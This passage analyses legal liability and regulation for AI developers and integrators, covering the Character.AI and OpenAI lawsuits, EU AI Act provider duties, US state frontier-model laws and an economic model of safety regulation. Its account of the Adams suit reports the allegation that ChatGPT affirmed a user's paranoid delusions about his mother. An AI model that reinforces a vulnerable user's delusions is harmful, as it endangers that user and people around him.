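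A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, including Google. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants also agreed to settle four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes the filing's "mediated settlement in principle" and adds that the settlements still needed to be finalised and approved by the court. The companies did not disclose the terms, so it is not known whether Google paid anything. Even a large payment would be weak evidence that Google was responsible, because companies also settle doubtful claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

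*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. A family that wins a case against a bankrupt company may have to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a practical reason to name a start-up's richer partner, even if that partner had little to do with the product.

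### The Adams estate's suit

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. He had been talking for months to ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco on 11 December 2025.

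The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid delusions. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, the complaint says the chatbot told him that his mother's blinking printer was a surveillance device and that she knew it was being used against him. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) calls the lawsuit the first against an AI company over harm to a third party. The estate's law firm, Edelson (2026), says it is also the first wrongful-death case against a chatbot maker to name Microsoft.

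The estate accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release in 2024 "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", as quoted by Fortune (2025). Microsoft was not the integrator in this case, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product. The estate also alleges that Microsoft profited from GPT-4o and is liable for "the unsafe model it endorsed and helped bring to market", according to Carrier Management (2025). It says Altman overrode the safety team's objections in order to launch the model early. In a separate suit against OpenAI, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company cut months of the model's safety testing to one week.

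These are the plaintiffs' allegations. To succeed with its account of Microsoft's role, the estate would probably have to prove that Microsoft approved the release and knew about the shortened tests, and that its approval made a difference. The joint safety board would have been the obvious place for Microsoft to give approval. But if Microsoft had no power to keep GPT-4o out of ChatGPT, OpenAI could have launched it without that approval.

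Carrier Management notes that GPT-4o's system card credits Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment". OpenAI had thanked them in the same words for GPT-4, and the credit does not show that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's launch. The board's records would be much better evidence. If the case gets far enough for the estate to obtain them, they could also show whether either company has a veto.

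### The defendants' answers and the state of the case

OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it would review the filings and that it was still improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Microsoft declined to comment immediately.

In related cases, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service" rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court in the Adams case agrees, the strict product-liability claims against OpenAI and Microsoft could fail, though the negligence claims could continue. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in a case over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT. That defence is harder to use against Adams's estate because she was not the one talking to the chatbot, but OpenAI could still argue that her son's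 actions caused her death.

On 3 February 2026, a judge coordinated the Adams suit with 11 others against OpenAI so that one court could handle their common questions. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the coordination and the estate opposed it, but gives no position for Microsoft. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. In late May, Edelson still described Microsoft as a defendant. The Hindustan Times's November 2026 round-up of suits against OpenAI includes the Greenwich deaths but reports no ruling on them.

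Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court, where a judge ruled on 13 April 2026 that both suits could continue. Microsoft appears to be a defendant only in the other suit. Hagens Berman, the law firm that brought the federal case, lists the defendants as OpenAI companies, Altman, and unnamed employees and investors, although Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the defendants in the two suits as the same. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over another death linked to GPT-4o, describes Microsoft's financial stake in OpenAI but does not name Microsoft as a defendant. The lawyers who left Microsoft out may expect OpenAI to be able to pay any damages itself, or may think Microsoft's involvement is too hard to prove.

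### Whether joining a review creates liability

The Adams suit suggests that commercial partners may have a legal reason to stay out of safety reviews. The estate could hardly accuse Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release if Microsoft had taken no part in reviewing the model. Joining a review gives a partner a say in the decision, but it may also create a duty to the people the model could harm.

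Some legal rules support this advice. Under the test Conway used, a negligence defendant must have been able to control the risk, and a veto over a release is a form of control. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, which a partner is less likely to have if it never sees the test results. Another claim, negligent undertaking, applies to someone who takes on a task that protects others and does it carelessly. The plaintiff must usually show something more, such as that the carelessness increased the danger or that someone relied on the work. Michael Lines makes this claim against OpenAI, but a plaintiff could try it against a partner too. If a developer skips a test because its partner promised to run it, and the partner never does, the partner might be liable for harm the test would have prevented.

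Staying out of a review may not protect a company from liability. Garcia's component claim did not depend on Google having approved Character.AI's release, because a company that supplies a defective part can be liable for it without having any say over the finished product. Google's refusal to release LaMDA did not protect it either, and Garcia used research by Google employees as evidence that the company knew the danger.

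The advice is worst for an integrator. When Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, reportedly without the joint board's approval, Microsoft was itself offering the product. If the chatbot had contributed to someone's death, the family could have sued Microsoft for negligence and used the missing review as evidence. A careful review would have helped Microsoft show that it had taken reasonable care, though it would not have guaranteed a successful defence, especially against a strict-liability claim.

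Incentives differ between a partner that only invests in the developer and supplies computing power and one that builds the model into its own product. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $100m of harm, and a joint review cuts that chance to 1%. Any partner a court finds liable pays the full $100m.

| Partner | Joins the review | Chance of harm | Chance of liability if harm occurs | Expected cost |
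|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor and cloud supplier | No | 2% | 10% | $0.2m |
| Investor and cloud supplier | Yes | 1% | 40% | $0.4m |
| Integrator | No | 2% | 70% | $1.4m |
| Integrator | Yes | 1% | 50% | $0.5m |

Joining saves the integrator $0.9m but costs the investor $0.2m, even though the review prevents $1m of expected harm. With these figures, joining would save the investor money only if the review cut the chance of harm below 0.5%. The argument against joint review therefore has some force for a partner in the position Microsoft allegedly held with ChatGPT, but not for Microsoft as the maker of Bing Chat.

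The developer could solve the investor's problem by agreeing to cover any liability that comes from the review. That promise is worth much less from a start-up that may go bankrupt than from a company with OpenAI's revenue.

A partner's legal risk also depends on the terms of its review. The Adams estate alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o knowing that the tests had been cut short. A partner that learns of shortened tests can refuse its approval and put its reasons in writing. If it has a veto, its refusal stops the launch. If its role is only advisory, the developer may launch anyway, and the partner would then be supplying computing power while knowing about the danger. A plaintiff could call that aiding and abetting. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a partner either to insist on a veto or to avoid looking at the test results.

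## What statutes require of developers and integrators

Unlike lawsuits, which assign responsibility after someone has been hurt, statutes mostly set duties beforehand. Suppose a developer in California gives an American integrator a checkpoint for testing. The developer has not finished its own safety tests or agreed to a launch, but the integrator builds the checkpoint into a chatbot and opens the chatbot to users in Europe, California and New York.

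The integrator has probably broken its contract. It is harder to tell whether either company has broken a statute, because the main laws on frontier models do not require the developer's approval before release. The answer depends mostly on which company supplied the model, where, and for what purpose.

### Roles and thresholds in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the products built around models. The provider of a general-purpose AI model develops the model, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A downstream provider builds a model into a system and supplies that system. A deployer, such as a bank that buys a chatbot for its staff, uses a system in its work.

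These roles roughly match the developer, the integrator and the integrator's business customers, but one company can hold several. OpenAI, for example, supplies both the GPT model and the ChatGPT system, while Microsoft's Copilot system uses OpenAI's model (Schnurr 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*).

Two thresholds determine which rules apply to a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs poses systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious damage across the EU, and places further duties on its provider.

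The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For models put on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines on these duties are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the duties, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

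### What the developer owes the integrator

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. The first, for regulators, covers how the provider trained and tested the model, including "the results of its evaluation" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request it.

The second set is for integrators, and the provider must supply it without being asked. The European Commission says the set covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type and origin of the model's data.

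The first set includes evaluation results, but the Commission does not list them in the second. An integrator could argue that it needs them anyway, because the documents must let it understand the model's capabilities and limitations. But the list does not clearly entitle it to the developer's safety reports. The integrator in the example could have received everything on the list and still not learned why the developer was hesitating.

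An integrator that does not get the required documents can complain to the Commission (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The channel covers breaches by the model's provider, so it does not help a developer whose partner launches too early.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from theft and misuse.

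A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOPs. Providers plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to make this estimate before the main training run. The Commission may therefore learn of a frontier model before any partner has a copy. The notice gives the amount of computation the model will need, and the provider does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

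The guidelines count all versions a developer makes of a model as one model, from the start of its main training run. An uncleared checkpoint is therefore part of that model, and if the developer already sells another version in the EU, the developer's duties under Article 55 cover the checkpoint too. This also makes it harder to avoid a review by calling a release a mere version of an approved model, because the developer would still have to keep assessing that model's risks.

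The Commission says this assessment may include more thorough work before key decisions about the model. A first release is an obvious example, but here the integrator made the decision alone. The developer could argue that it was still testing the checkpoint. A regulator might reply that the developer should have finished its tests before giving the integrator a copy that could be launched, because controlling access is one way to reduce the risk.

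Filters in the integrator's product do not remove the developer's duties. A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as the reason. Safeguards count only as part of the work that Article 55 requires. The Act therefore keeps the model's risks separate from the product's, even when users can reach the model only through a well-protected product.

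### When the integrator becomes the model's provider

These duties apply to whichever company first supplies the model on the EU market in the course of business. Supplying it through an API or a cloud service counts, as does copying it onto a customer's computers. If the developer had given the checkpoint to an integrator in the EU, the Commission would normally consider the model on the market from that moment, even before any launch.

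The developer might object that it supplied the checkpoint only for testing. The Act's definition excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, but it is unclear whether that exclusion covers tests by a commercial partner.

In the example, the developer handed over the checkpoint in the United States, so the model reached the EU market only when the integrator launched its chatbot there. The Commission still treats the developer as the model's provider, even though the developer never agreed to the launch. But if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of the model in products meant for the EU, the integrator becomes the provider.

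| What happened | Who is the model's provider? |
|---|---|
| The developer supplies the model to an integrator in the EU | Developer |
| The developer supplies it elsewhere without excluding the EU, and the integrator launches in the EU | Developer |
| The same, but the developer has clearly excluded the EU | Integrator |
| The integrator adds only instructions and filters | Developer |
| The integrator modifies the model with more than a third of the original training compute | Normally the integrator, for the modified model |

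A contract that allows use "for testing only" may not exclude the EU clearly enough, because it does not mention the EU. A safer clause would forbid any use there, including inside another company's product, until the developer consents in writing. The integrator would then have a strong reason to wait, because if it launched without consent, it would have to document training data it had never seen and assess the risks of a model it might not be able to change.

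The last row of the table depends on how much the integrator changes the model. The Commission's general test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If the developer trained its model with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs, an integrator would pass the threshold by using more than 2 × 10^25 FLOPs to modify it.

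If the integrator does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, the same fallback that Microsoft's 2026 framework uses. That is a sixth of the threshold in the example, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret can make its partner responsible for a smaller modification.

The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently pass this threshold. Microsoft's customised version of GPT-4 for Bing would have passed only if Microsoft had done the work itself and used more than a third of GPT-4's training compute. But fine-tuning can weaken safeguards with very little computation. Such a change might make the integrator a provider under the general test, because it raises systemic risk, even though it falls far below the compute threshold. A company that relies only on that threshold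 could therefore misjudge whether it is a provider.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it may also be unclear which company modified it. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, so the developer could be responsible for changes its customer requested. An integrator that becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk needs to document only the modification, but it must also notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

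### Written agreements for high-risk products

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include many products used in hiring, lending and medicine. These rules do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products.

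If the integrator uses the uncleared checkpoint to rank job applicants after those rules take effect, the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the integrator and the company that supplies the model to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply with the Act.

Both companies must make this agreement. If they have none, both may be in breach, although the developer could argue that it never supplied the checkpoint for a hiring tool. Article 25 does not give the developer a right to approve the launch, but the companies could use the agreement to state which checkpoint the integrator may release and who must consent.

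An integrator's customer can also become the provider of a high-risk system, for example if an employer turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then help the employer comply, and the 2026 amendments specify that this help includes information on "known limitations and failure modes" and access for testing. This is closer to what a company needs to judge readiness than the Article 53 documents are. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

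Schnurr points out that the Act does not define how much information is enough. He sees some advantage in this, because companies can adapt their agreements to different products. But a developer that fears open-ended demands may refuse to supply high-risk products, including medical ones that could do a lot of good. His paper is part of a series supported by several companies, including Microsoft, though the conclusions are his own.

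He also shows how information can get lost along a longer chain. A hospital supplier that builds a high-risk tool on Copilot buys from Microsoft and may have no contract with OpenAI, and Microsoft can pass on only what it knows about OpenAI's model. AI agents add to the problem because they may call web services while running. The company behind such a service may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system, and the system's provider would struggle to get a written agreement from that company.

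### The EU's Product Liability Directive

If the chatbot injures someone, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may require the companies to pay. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Like the US claims for strict product liability, it does not require the injured person to prove carelessness.

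The maker of a finished product, usually the integrator, is liable if a defect in it causes harm. The maker of a component is also liable if the component is defective, makes the finished product defective, and became part of it with the product maker's consent. An AI model can be a component, and an integrator that builds one into its chatbot has consented. The claimant does not have to show that the developer helped design the chatbot. Under the Florida law in the case against Google, showing that a component supplier helped design the finished product was one way to make the supplier liable.

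Withholding approval could help the developer more here than under the AI Act. A manufacturer has a defence if it did not put the product on the market, and the developer could argue that it supplied an unfinished checkpoint only for testing. The defence would be weaker if the developer supplied the checkpoint as part of its ordinary business, or kept serving it through an API after learning of the launch.

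A component maker can also avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. In the earlier example of the travel agency whose chatbot invented booking terms, the developer could argue that the agency failed to supply the real ones. It could not make that kind of argument if the model gave dangerous advice despite sensible instructions.

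If the developer and the integrator are both liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from either. An unsigned online guide, agentliability-eu.pages.dev, describes the rule similarly. A contract between the two companies can settle how they share the cost, but it cannot take away the injured person's claim. A clause forbidding launch before clearance therefore mainly helps the developer recover money from the integrator afterwards.

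Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. This evidence could include the developer's tests and its reasons for withholding clearance. If the integrator knew those reasons and launched anyway, the disclosure would be embarrassing, though the claimant would not need it to prove fault.

The directive works through national legislation, so an injured person will normally sue under the law of an EU country. Countries can make its rules stricter or more lenient only where it allows, but national law still governs how liable companies divide the cost. If a country misses the deadline for passing that legislation, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, and older national rules may apply for longer.

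The directive also lets people claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of property or data. A chatbot that insults its users, as Bing Chat did, would rarely cause such harm.

### California, New York and Illinois

US state laws on frontier models focus on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

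California law requires a frontier developer to publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law does not require the state to approve the model.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This differs from what a deployer does under the EU's AI Act. An integrator is a third party, so a developer that supplies a model for a commercial product deploys it at the handover. The developer should have published its report by then, even if the integrator's launch is months away.

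The law makes an exception when the developer provides the model mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate it. The checkpoint in the example seems to fit this exception because the developer supplied it for tests, so the developer would not count as having deployed it. The integrator has no duty to publish a report if it has never trained a frontier model. Users could then receive an unreviewed frontier model without either company breaking the reporting rule.

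The gap is smaller if the model runs on the developer's servers. Once the developer knows that the integrator's customers are using the checkpoint, it seems to be making the checkpoint available for use if it keeps answering their requests. The gap is also smaller if the integrator trains its own frontier models, as some of the largest technology companies do. Read literally, the reporting duty applies to a frontier developer that deploys a new frontier model, even one it did not train. A court might find that this reading stretches the law beyond its purpose.

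New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined deployment to include making a model "foreseeably available" to third parties. Giving a working copy to a partner that was eager to launch might therefore have counted as deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's disclosure rules.

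Whether an integrator's launch triggers the developer's duties depends on how the statute defines "developer" and "deployment." The same is true of any state law with this structure, including Illinois' SB 315. If a law counts the handover to the integrator as deployment, the developer's duty applies before the public launch. If it counts only the public launch, it must also specify which company has to act when the integrator launches alone.

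### A weak rule for integrators

Lawmakers could close the gap by giving integrators more duties, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* provides a reason to be careful. In this 2025 paper, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model a developer that builds a certain level of safety into a model and an integrator that can then add more. Revenue rises with the product's final safety, and the firms share it. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

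- Developer's profit = δ*r*s₁ − c₀s₀²
- Integrator's profit = (1 − δ)*r*s₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²

Here s₀ is the safety the developer provides, s₁ is the final safety, *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, and δ is the developer's share of that revenue. The constants c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both. The integrator will leave the market if it expects a loss.

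The table uses *r* = c₀ = c₁ = 1, as in one of the paper's examples, and assumes that the firms share revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Integrator must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Integrator must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and integrator 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

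Without a rule, each firm contributes 0.25 to safety, and the product reaches 0.50. Setting a minimum of 0.49 for the integrator makes the product slightly less safe, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The integrator must now reach 0.49 to sell anything, so the developer can stop spending on safety and still receive its share of the revenue. The integrator does all the safety work and barely breaks even.

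The third row shows that a strong rule for the integrator lets the developer take the whole profit without reducing safety. With suitable rules for both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns about a third more than without any rule. The firms could not achieve this through an informal agreement, because the integrator would profit from breaking it once the developer had done its work. Regulation makes the agreement credible, which could explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

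Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that in every version of this simple model where both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak rule will backfire. A rule cannot backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the firms would have reached without it. They also find that weak rules can backfire in simulations where firms invest in performance as well as safety.

The result assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that the regulator can measure safety as a single number, and that every firm that stays in the market complies. It also assumes that the integrator can make up for the developer's neglect, at a cost, which in practice it often cannot do. If adding safety is very expensive for the integrator, the developer has less room to cut back on it, because the integrator would otherwise abandon the product. This reduces the risk of backfiring but does not eliminate it.

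A developer and an integrator could agree by contract on minimum tests and penalties, which would do some of what a regulator does. Article 25 of the EU AI Act will push them to do this for high-risk products. The theoretical model leaves out such enforceable safety agreements. Contracts work less well for harm to outsiders, which the two firms may be willing to ignore.

The EU's Act comes closest to the last row of the table, but only for high-risk products built on general-purpose models, and only from December 2027. The state laws put most of their duties on developers. The paper finds that rules for developers alone can raise safety, but perhaps less than rules for both developers and integrators would. This finding gives only limited support for regulating integrators as well, because the state laws mainly require disclosure, not a minimum level of safety.

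### Rules for companies that modify models

Williams and colleagues discuss three ways to deal with companies that modify someone else's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by giving it tools and other software:

- Lawmakers could regulate these companies directly, for example by making them test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This targets the company that made the change. But there are a great many such companies, some of them individuals, and one set of rules is unlikely to suit them all.
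- Lawmakers could make the original developer limit what others can do to its model. There are few developers and they have more money and expertise. But they may forbid useful changes to protect themselves. A regulator would also have no direct power over the modifier if the developer's measures failed.
- Lawmakers could add no new rules and instead clarify existing liability law or publish voluntary guidance. This would burden companies least, but it might not reduce the risk enough.

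They recommend starting with guidance for both developers and modifiers, and including some protection against dangerous modifications in any new rules for developers. Governments should add rules for modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense if developers' safeguards hold, but governments may need the rules for modifiers sooner if fine-tuning easily removes those safeguards.

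A duty that begins at the integrator's launch would also add evidence at the stage where regulators already have most of it. Batzolis and colleagues compared the EU's Act with two sets of voluntary standards and found that requirements to produce evidence, such as logs and reports, cluster around distribution and use. The most consequential choices, such as which training data to use and how to make the model behave, come earlier, when regulators see least. The EU's early notification rule helps a little by alerting the Commission that a large model is coming, but it provides little information about whether the model is safe.

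None of this fully covers the integrator in the example, which did not modify the checkpoint. Williams and colleagues exclude companies that use a model unchanged, and the EU's compute test does not apply to them either. The integrator's fault was launching too early. A rule against that could forbid any company from offering a frontier checkpoint to the public until someone has completed the required safety assessment, and require both the developer and the integrator to record who completed it. The rule would not need to give the developer a veto over a product it merely disliked. But it would have to define which small trials count as an offer to the public, or an integrator could avoid the rule by calling its launch a test.
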